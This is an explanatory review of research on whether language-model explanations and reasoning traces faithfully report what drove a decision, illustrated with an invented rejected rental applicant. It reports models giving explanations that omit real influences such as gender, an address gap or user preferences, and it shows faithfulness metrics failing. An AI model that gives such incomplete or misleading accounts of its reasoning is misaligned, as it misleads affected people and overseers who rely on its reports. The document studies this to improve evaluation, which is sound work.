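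In a real decision, the influence is more likely to come from a document than from a sentence that urges a particular answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, for example that the user was politically liberal. The information came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool, such as an email search, and was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference. When the answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state in their traces that they were tailoring it if the information had come through a tool, and less likely still if they had to infer the preference. The share of such answers with an acknowledgement was 77 percentage points lower with a tool than with a message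 for one model, but only 8 points lower for another.

The questions were about politics and ethics, so the size of the effect may differ for a rental file. But Pereira's address gap is the kind of influence the models tended to leave out. The model has to infer the gap from a list of dates, and her application contains no instruction to mark her down.

A trace that passes a planted-cue test mentions one influence, the cue that the testers added, but it may still omit others. A trace that fails has left out something that changed the answer, although *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the cue.

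### Changing a whole concept

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) examines the influence of facts already in the input, rather than a planted cue that testers choose in advance. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of cases and age in 62%, but never gender. Matton and colleagues then swapped only the candidates' genders. GPT-3.5 now preferred the 54-year-old, who had become the woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

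Their method extends this to every concept in a question, meaning a unit such as "the candidates' ages" and not a single word. A second language model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. For each concept, the method calculates two numbers:

causal effect = the average difference between the model's answers to the changed questions and its answers to the original

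explanation-implied effect = how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered

The difference in the first line is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects, and can fall below zero if they cite the wrong ones. The score detects both irrelevant citations and omissions, whereas an inserted-word test detects only omissions.

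On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With so few questions, the scores are very uncertain. The plausible range for GPT-3.5 on the stereotype questions is 0.42 to 1.00, so the ranking of the three models is unreliable.

In one medical question, a patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the behaviour was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the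 information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, so ambiguity alone had not stopped them from choosing. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which makes models avoid potentially harmful judgements about social groups. A user would have been given a reasonable explanation for the refusal, but one that left out part of the cause.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies an automated search of this kind to hiring, university admissions and loans, using 2,500 synthetic applications for the loans. It reports a factor only if it doesn't appear in the reasoning traces and changing it shifts the decisions by more than chance would explain. A company could use such a search to find out which factors its explanations tend to leave out, but an applicant would still need to know whether her own explanation had left one out.

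### Necessity and sufficiency scores

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the bank BNY, tests individual explanations from more recent commercial models. Saying that a factor influenced a decision can mean that the decision would have been different without it, or that the factor was enough to produce the decision. The paper measures these separately.

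Let y be the model's original output. To measure necessity, they change one factor f, leave everything else alone, and run the altered input three times:

PN(f) = (number of runs in which the output is not y) ÷ (number of valid runs)

To measure sufficiency, they keep f as it was and remove or mask the other factors that they can change, again in three runs:

PS(f) = (number of runs in which the output is still y) ÷ (number of valid runs)

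With three valid runs, each score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

In the first of their two tasks, the model recommends one of 13 financial advisors to a client. The testers used 100 synthetic client profiles, each with 18 factors such as age, financial goals and investible assets. To test whether a factor was necessary, they replaced its value with the most different valid one, for example changing the youngest age group to the oldest. To test whether it was sufficient, they replaced the other 17 values with "unknown" but kept the list of advisors.

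In the second task, prompt monitoring, the model reads a request to a chatbot and rates its risk from 1 to 5. Each of the 100 requests combined something ordinary with three or four risky passages, such as an attempt to extract data or a demand for illegal advice. The testers could delete any one of these passages, or keep one and delete the rest. Any change in the rating counted as a different output.

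In both tasks, the model gave its decision and then ranked the three factors that had influenced it most. The instructions told it to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different, and whether that factor alone would determine the outcome, so vague instructions can't explain a bad ranking. The model had to choose the factors from a fixed list. When models could use their own words, about 93% of the entries in an advisor explanation changed when they were asked again, partly because of rephrasing. With the fixed list, about 24% changed.

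### The two scores for Pereira's application

The property company could run both procedures on Pereira's application. Suppose it treats the rejection as the output, so that any score below 60 counts as the same decision. It tests five factors with three runs for each score. All the numbers are invented.

| Factor | Changed to | Scores with only this factor changed | PN | Scores with only this factor kept | PS |
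|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $3,900 | $6,000 | 52, 50, 53 | 0 | 57, 61, 58 | 2/3 |
| Seven months in job | Seven years | 51, 61, 54 | 1/3 | 63, 58, 62 | 1/3 |
| Good reference | Poor reference | 41, 39, 42 | 0 | 74, 71, 73 | 0 |
| Previous address | Another district | 49, 47, 50 | 0 | 64, 62, 65 | 0 |
| Four-month address gap | No gap | 66, 65, 67 | 1 | 52, 49, 54 | 1 |

The address gap scores 1 on both measures. Removing it led to acceptance in every run, and keeping it while hiding the other four factors led to rejection in every run. When the model was given only Pereira's income, it rejected her in two runs out of three, but raising her income to $6,000 never led to acceptance. The explanation she received cited her income first and her recent employment second. Citing income is partly supported as a claim about what was sufficient for rejection, but it is false as a claim about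 what she would have to change.

For sufficiency, income scores higher than employment, which matches the explanation's order, so the rank correlation would be 1. For necessity, the order is reversed and the correlation is −1. The company can't tell from either correlation that the explanation left out the gap. To detect that, it has to compare the cited factors with the uncited ones. The explanation fails this comparison on both measures, because the gap scores 1 on each, while the weakest cited factor scores 0 for necessity and 1/3 for sufficiency.

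If the model had cited the gap instead, its explanation would have passed, and the company would have good evidence that removing the gap from this application, with everything else the same, changes the decision. The company still would not know whether the model would reject this application with a shorter gap, or whether a gap would lead it to reject another applicant. A necessity score of zero shows only that one particular change made no difference. Changing the income to $10,000 might still have changed the decision. If two factors were each enough for a rejection, both could score zero. Pawar and colleagues found that the size of the change matters in practice. When they replaced a value with a similar one instead of a very different one, the average necessity score of the first-cited factor in the advisor task fell from 0.573 to 0.412.

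These results don't show what happened inside the model. The table would look the same whether the model's parameters linked address gaps with evictions or simply favoured complete forms. Passing the test would not prove that the explanation was a report of the model's own workings, because an unexplained gap is an obvious reason to give for a rejection, and a letting agent who had never seen the model might have guessed it. Pawar and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a set of testable claims about the model's behaviour and do not claim to recover its internal reasoning.

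### How often the models cited the strongest factors

Pawar and colleagues tested five models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. They report eight because they count GPT-5.4 four times, at different levels of reasoning effort. The table gives averages over these eight settings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the model listed its three factors in the order of their measured scores, and a random order would average zero.

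| Task | Measure | Rank correlation for the three cited factors | Responses in which an uncited factor outscored the weakest cited one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommendation | Necessity | 0.349 | 57.6% |
| Advisor recommendation | Sufficiency | 0.354 | 58.1% |
| Prompt monitoring | Necessity | 0.431 | 25.8% |
| Prompt monitoring | Sufficiency | 0.580 | 8.9% |

On average, the models' rankings were better than random, but someone who assumed the first factor listed was the most important would often be wrong. Results also varied widely. For necessity in prompt monitoring, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.711, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of 0.014, which is no better than a random ranking.

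Omission rates were much lower in prompt monitoring, but that test was also easier. A request contained at most four risky passages, so a model that named three could leave out only one. In the advisor task, a model that named three factors left out 15, and the test compared the highest score among those 15 with the lowest among the three. Each score also came from only three runs, so some uncited factors will have outscored a cited one by chance.

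Luck is unlikely to account for all of the influence measured for uncited factors. In the advisor task, the strongest uncited factor had an average necessity score of 0.698. That is almost as high as the factor the models ranked first (0.731) and well above the second (0.583) and third (0.482). The three cited factors together averaged 0.584, slightly higher than the 0.561 for the three strongest uncited ones. Most of the cited factors were therefore real influences, but the models left out others that were about as strong.

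More reasoning improved GPT-5.4's choice of factors. It omitted a factor with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of its advisor explanations with reasoning switched off, and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order in which it listed the factors did not improve as steadily.

In prompt monitoring, the models cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating. This mismatch could mislead a reviewer. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to cite the category that sounds most critical.

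There was no such mismatch in the advisor task. Over all the profiles, the factors that the models cited most often also had the highest average necessity, with a correlation of 0.903 across the 18 factors. But more than half of the individual explanations left out a factor that scored higher than one they included. A company that checked only the averages could conclude that its explanations were sound, even though many people had received an incomplete list.

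## Does the explanation let a reader predict what the model will do?

Pawar and colleagues could score an explanation because they made the model choose its factors from a fixed list. Most explanations are ordinary prose, which researchers can test by giving it to a reader. The reader sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. The researchers check the prediction by running the changed input through the model. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader make these predictions.

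The explanation Pereira received would do badly on this test. Someone who read that her income was low and her job recent would expect the model to accept her if she earned $6,000 a month, and expect a complete address history to make no difference. In the invented results above, the model still rejected her with the higher income but accepted her with a complete address history, so both predictions would be wrong.

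### Generality and precision

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 let a reader predict the models' answers to related questions. In their opening example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explains that people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answers that it isn't.

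They use two measures. Let C be the set of follow-up questions for which a reader can infer the model's answer from the explanation. Then:

precision = (number of questions in C where the reader's inference matches the model's answer) ÷ (number of questions in C)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two questions in C)

The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because a reader can apply it to more kinds of questions. A general explanation can still be imprecise. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader can predict its answer for any bird, but the prediction for penguins will be wrong if the model answers that they can't fly.

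In the main experiment, language models wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a yes/no answer. Human annotators then inferred the model's answer when they thought the explanation settled it, which happened for about 59% of the questions. Precision, the share of these inferences that matched the model's actual answer, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

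Chen and colleagues tested whether precision would be lower for bad explanations. When the models had to justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although people's ratings correlated moderately with one another (0.388). A company that chose the explanations its customers found most plausible would therefore have no reason to expect them to help customers predict the model's behaviour better.

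### Separating the explanation from what the reader already knows

A badly chosen follow-up question can test general knowledge instead of the explanation. In one sample question that Chen and colleagues gave to the models, the explanation is that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so the two would not balance on a scale. The follow-up asks whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. A reader can tell from the explanation that the model compares weights, but not what weight it would use for a dollar bill. A reader who knows that a bill weighs about a gram will predict "yes". If the model has the wrong weight for the bill, it will answer "no" while following its explanation exactly.

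Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to argue that follow-up questions should stay close to the original input. They also address the problem that a reader can often predict the model's answer without any explanation, for instance by assuming that it will stay the same. Chen and colleagues measured prediction accuracy only with explanations, so their results can't show how much the explanations improved it.

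The newer study therefore has readers make each prediction with and without the explanation. Let A₀ be their accuracy without it and A₁ their accuracy with it. Then:

simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀)

Suppose accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80. The gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 0.33. The explanations removed a third of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a gain of only 0.05 but an NSG of 0.50, because there were fewer errors to remove. An NSG of 1 means readers with explanations predicted every answer correctly. Zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

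### Predicting 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether or not an employee was likely to leave soon. A program generated the moral dilemmas. For the other six datasets, the changed input was another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoided implausible cases such as an executive on an entry-level salary. They sampled 1,000 pairs of inputs from each dataset.

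The 18 models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and the experiments took place in January 2026. Each model gave an answer, a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors. The order of these parts varied at random, so some explanations came before the answer and were not strictly post-hoc. Five language models then acted as readers, with instructions to predict the other model's answer even if they disagreed with it.

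Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table gives results for six of the models, averaged over the five predictors. Its last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
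|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The size of the benefit depends on the reader as well as the explanation. Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the five predictors, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. A reader who can already tell how a model is likely to treat a case has less to learn from its explanation.

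### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible discussion of a case might help a reader predict what the model will do, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

The models' own explanations worked better than the substitutes in every family. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Other researchers have tested this claim more directly.

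In one example, a saleswoman in her thirties had been in an entry-level job for less than three years, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's focused on her low salary and junior position given her age and education. In the changed record, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about both models' answers for the changed record when they read each model's own explanation, and wrong about both when the explanations were swapped.

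On average, substitute explanations from other models delivered between 88% and 95% of the benefit, depending on the model family. Another capable model could therefore have supplied most of what the predictors learned by looking at the same case and the same answer. An explanation can help a reader predict what a model will do without revealing much that is specific to that model.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

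Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. The definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right beforehand, so the explanation may not have caused all of these errors. Some may also have occurred because models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. But based on repeated runs of Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, this randomness could account for only a minority of the errors that remained.

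In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. GPT-5.2 explained that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people, and Claude cited a principle of "not taking active measures" that would harm others.

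Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. The principle still applied, so a reader who believed it would have predicted that the car would continue. Both models chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The explanations had presented the choice as neutral between the two groups, but it depended on gender.

An explanation can also mislead by omitting factors that affected the prediction. Using census data from 1994, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as a manager earned more than $50,000. Its explanation gave her occupation as the dominant factor and discussed the pay gap between men and women, but did not mention race or marital status. For a Black, divorced woman whose record was otherwise the same, it predicted an income below $50,000. Because race and marital status were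 changed together, the example can't show whether one or both affected the prediction.

Such cases were not typical of the income data. Misleading explanations became more common when education or occupation was changed, but not when race, sex or age was. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly have trouble expressing the relevant considerations and are not generally hiding social bias. Explanations helped much less on the moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, against 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning the predictors would have done much better without its explanations.

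### When people make the predictions

All five readers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 volunteers, university students who mostly used language models often. The researchers chose 50 yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered and wrote or generated seven follow-up questions for each. The volunteers first predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-up questions after seeing only the original question and GPT-4's answer to it. In a second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. They had to guess every time and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

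After readers saw the explanations, their accuracy in predicting the model's output rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. No comparison group repeated the task without explanations, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

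The kind of follow-up question mattered far more than the explanation. Language models wrote three of the seven sets of questions freely, and the other four sets changed the original question in a specific way. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?", or "a car" might become "a sports car".

| Follow-up questions | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
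|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Premise changed | 36% | 40% |
| Context added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity or degree changed | 82% | 84% |

Without explanations, people's accuracy in predicting the model ranged from 36% to 82%, but explanations never changed accuracy by more than 6 percentage points. A single figure for how well people predict a model is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the questions.

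The questions with a changed premise show why an explanation may not help a reader predict the model's answer. GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, citing their shape and weight, their purpose, and the damage they would suffer. The follow-up question was about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. A reader can't tell from the explanation whether the Oscars' purpose and the damage would still be enough for GPT-4 to answer "no".

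According to the volunteers' written comments, explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and misled them when a persuasive detail had no bearing on the model's next answer. Hong and Roth give the example of a volunteer who abandoned a correct prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer took the comparison to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

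### Why models looked like better readers than people

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, and the explanations appeared to help the models much more than the volunteers. Average accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 30 for the weaker GPT-3.5. But unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer.

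Much of the gain came from models guessing more often. In one condition, GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's post-hoc explanations and predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written. Its overall accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. The share of questions on which it guessed rose from 75% to 91%, while its accuracy on those guesses rose only from 84% to 89%.

People and models also made the same prediction on only about 60% of the questions that both had answered, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But those annotators had passed a qualifying test and followed strict rules about what an explanation implied, so a language model may be a fair substitute for a trained annotator but a poor one for someone who has just received a letter.

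The study with volunteers weakens the case for applying the results of Mayne and colleagues to affected people. Their five predictors extracted useful information from the explanations. The volunteer study was small and used an older model, so it can't show that people would fail to do the same with explanations from newer models. But it does give a company reason to test whether people can, before it assumes that its applicants will benefit.

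### Traces, post-hoc explanations and attributions

Three studies compared post-hoc explanations with reasoning traces, which the model writes before its answer, and none found the traces clearly more useful. Chen and colleagues expected the traces to be more useful but found no clear difference. For the model readers in Hong and Roth's study, post-hoc explanations were very slightly better. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users were consistently more useful than the traces. They suggest that the relevant points may have been harder to find in the traces, which averaged 722 words against 135 for the explanations.

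*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later paper by Hong and Roth, found the opposite. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. Hong and Roth explained the first answer in each pair in several ways, and GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to the second question.

To compare feature attributions with prose explanations, the researchers turned the attributions into sentences. In one version, they filled in a template, such as one saying that the model relied mainly on a quoted sentence or that certain words were the most important. In another, a language model rewrote the selected evidence more fluently. The table shows how many more answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly with an explanation than without one.

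| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The traces' large advantage probably has to do with the task. In the paper's example of a helpful trace, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the trace, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which strongly suggests that the model will find no answer. Traces also helped GPT-5 mini predict models that had not written them. Traces from Llama 3 raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models.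 About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that helped predict any of the models.

The comparison between attributions and post-hoc explanations is more relevant to a rejected applicant. A plain template that quoted one influential sentence was three to five times as useful as the model's own justification, but the fluently rewritten attributions were less useful than the justification. If the same held for rental applications, Pereira might learn more from "The model relied mainly on the list of previous addresses" than from the polished sentences she received. But the test used small models and a language model as the reader, so the result is only a reason to try such templates with applicants.

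### Is predicting a model the same as understanding it?

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. This is reasonable, because someone who understands why a model rejected Pereira should be able to predict what it would do if her income doubled. The requirement is also testable, since anyone with access to the model can check the prediction.

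However, a faithful explanation may not help a reader predict the model's answers, and a reader may be able to predict them without one. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw parameters are a perfectly faithful account of it, yet no person could use them to predict an answer. A leasing agent who had seen hundreds of scores might notice that applicants with address gaps usually fail, and predict the next rejection without any idea of how the model processes a gap.

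A false explanation can also predict well if the factor it cites tends to accompany the real one. Suppose the model rejects applicants for address gaps, and applicants with low incomes often have them. An explanation based on income would predict many rejections correctly, and would fail only for someone like Pereira if her income rose and the gap remained. Drawing the changed inputs from real records makes them realistic but preserves this correlation. Changing a single factor distinguishes the two explanations better but may produce cases that would never occur.

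*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats an explanation as a claim about behaviour only, as Pawar and colleagues do. The researchers collected surprising outputs and edited the prompts to find out what had caused each one. In one case, a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the researchers changed it to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

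They then tested whether information from inside a model helps with prediction. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit would change a model's behaviour, with or without tools that describe the intermediate values in the model's calculation. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For one tool, an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had mattered. A reader needs that connection to predict the effect of a change, and a description of what is active inside the model may not supply it.

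Being able to predict a model's answer is also different from knowing whether the answer is right. GPT-5.2 was correct on only about two-thirds of the questions in the six datasets that had correct answers, so a reader who predicted its answers perfectly would have predicted a wrong answer about a third of the time.

### A reader who sees one decision

An average improvement is useful to the leasing agent because she reads many scores and explanations. If explanations raise her accuracy from 70% to 80%, she will make ten fewer errors in every hundred predictions. Over time, she can also notice when the model does something she didn't expect.

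Pereira has one score and one explanation. Even with the same improvement, her prediction would have a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and she could find out only by applying again. Karvonen and colleagues remark that predicting a model's response to a changed prompt is not useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model could run the changed prompt. The property company has that access but Pereira doesn't, so she depends more on the explanation and is less able to check it.

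She also wants to predict which change would turn her rejection into an acceptance. The explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues may have helped less with this than the averages suggest, because the predictors tended to expect changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a different one 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% with one. Its accuracy over all pairs rose by 10.9 percentage points. If about 63% of the answers stayed the same, the drop in these errors would account for the entire gain, and the explanations would have made it no better at predicting when the answer would change.

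The benefit also shrinks as cases become less alike. When Mayne and colleagues allowed the paired records to differ in up to five features, the NSG for Qwen3-32B was lower than when they differed in only one. By the time Pereira applies for another flat, her income, time in the job and address history may all have changed, which would make the explanation of her old score less useful for predicting the new one.

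## How far can the faithfulness tests be trusted?

Nobody can look up the true reason for a language model's output, so every test of an explanation measures something else and treats the result as a sign of faithfulness. If the property company tested Pereira's explanation this way, the score would be useful only if faithful explanations tend to score higher than unfaithful ones. That is hard to establish when nobody knows which explanations are faithful.

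Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to label which explanations are faithful, because people's ideas about how a model should reason influence their labels. The labels therefore partly measure how plausible an explanation seems.

### Giving a model a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, get around this by altering a model so that they know the reason for its answer in advance. They make two versions, one altered to give Berlin as the capital of France and the other to give London. Asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both versions answer "No", but for different reasons. For the Berlin version, "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is a faithful explanation and "No, because London is the capital of France" is an unfaithful one.

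The researchers then apply a faithfulness metric to both explanations of the Berlin version's answer and see which one scores higher. They repeat this for many pairs:

causal diagnosticity = (number of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) ÷ (number of pairs)

A perfect metric would score 1, and tossing a coin would score 0.5.

Three other tasks follow the same pattern. In the analogy task, a model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with "France". One version can rely on both cities being capitals. In the other, the researchers have changed some countries' capitals, so it can rely only on Paris being a city in France. In the counting task, a model counts the fruits in the list "countertop, grape, kiwifruit". The answer is two, even in a version that classes the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture. The last task requires several steps of reasoning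 from altered facts.

In the main experiments, the researchers altered the model by putting the new fact in its prompt, and used explanations written to match each alteration. When they changed the model's parameters instead, the metrics scored lower, but the pattern of results was similar.

### How the seven metrics scored

Two of the seven metrics are familiar from the tests above. Counterfactual Edits checks whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, and Simulatability checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the output. For four others, the tester alters a reasoning trace and checks whether the answer changes. Early Answering cuts the trace short, Adding Mistakes introduces an error, Filler Tokens replaces the trace with dots, and Paraphrasing rewords it, which should not change the answer. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that contributed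 to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation, and works for both post-hoc explanations and traces.

Each cell gives the causal diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B, followed by that for Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP (post-hoc) | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability (post-hoc) | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
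| Counterfactual Edits (post-hoc) | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Early Answering (trace) | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens (trace) | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes (trace) | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing (trace) | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
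| CC-SHAP (trace) | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric. It scored above 0.5 in all eight tests, but by a statistically significant margin in only five. No metric did significantly better than chance on the task with several steps. On fact checking, Filler Tokens scored the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time for Qwen but 28% of the time for Gemma. A tester could not fix this by reversing the metric, because it would then be wrong most of the time for Qwen.

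A score near zero can come from ties, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. A metric that only gives a yes or no will often give both explanations the same result. Counterfactual Edits probably scored zero because it couldn't separate the two explanations, which is still a failure but a less serious one than rating the unfaithful explanation higher.

The analogy scores deserve the least weight. If an alteration has worked, the altered model should assign a higher probability to the text of the faithful explanation than to the text of the unfaithful one. This happened nearly every time on fact checking but less than half the time on the analogy task, so the researchers' labels for the analogy explanations may often be wrong.

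Both models were small, but Zaman and Srivastava also tried four of the metrics on versions of Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. The results give no reason to expect the metrics to work better on larger models, although they don't show how well the metrics would work on the best current ones.

### A metric that runs backwards

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared metrics with human labels after all. They used a public collection of about 1,300 reasoning traces from four models, which human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful. One of the metrics removes a single step of the trace at a time:

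step-removal score = average over all steps of |p(answer | full trace) − p(answer | trace without that step)|

A high score is supposed to indicate that the answer depends on the steps, and therefore that the trace is faithful. The researchers measured how often the metric ranked a random faithful trace above a random unfaithful one. On 633 traces from the two models that had these scores, the rate was 0.349, significantly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

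Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so removing a step changes little. If the model has built a trace around an answer it already had, the answer may depend more heavily on the exact text. Among traces with correct answers, the faithful ones had an average score of 0.230, while those labelled as post-hoc rationalisations averaged 0.405. A company that used this metric to choose between explanations could choose the less faithful ones.

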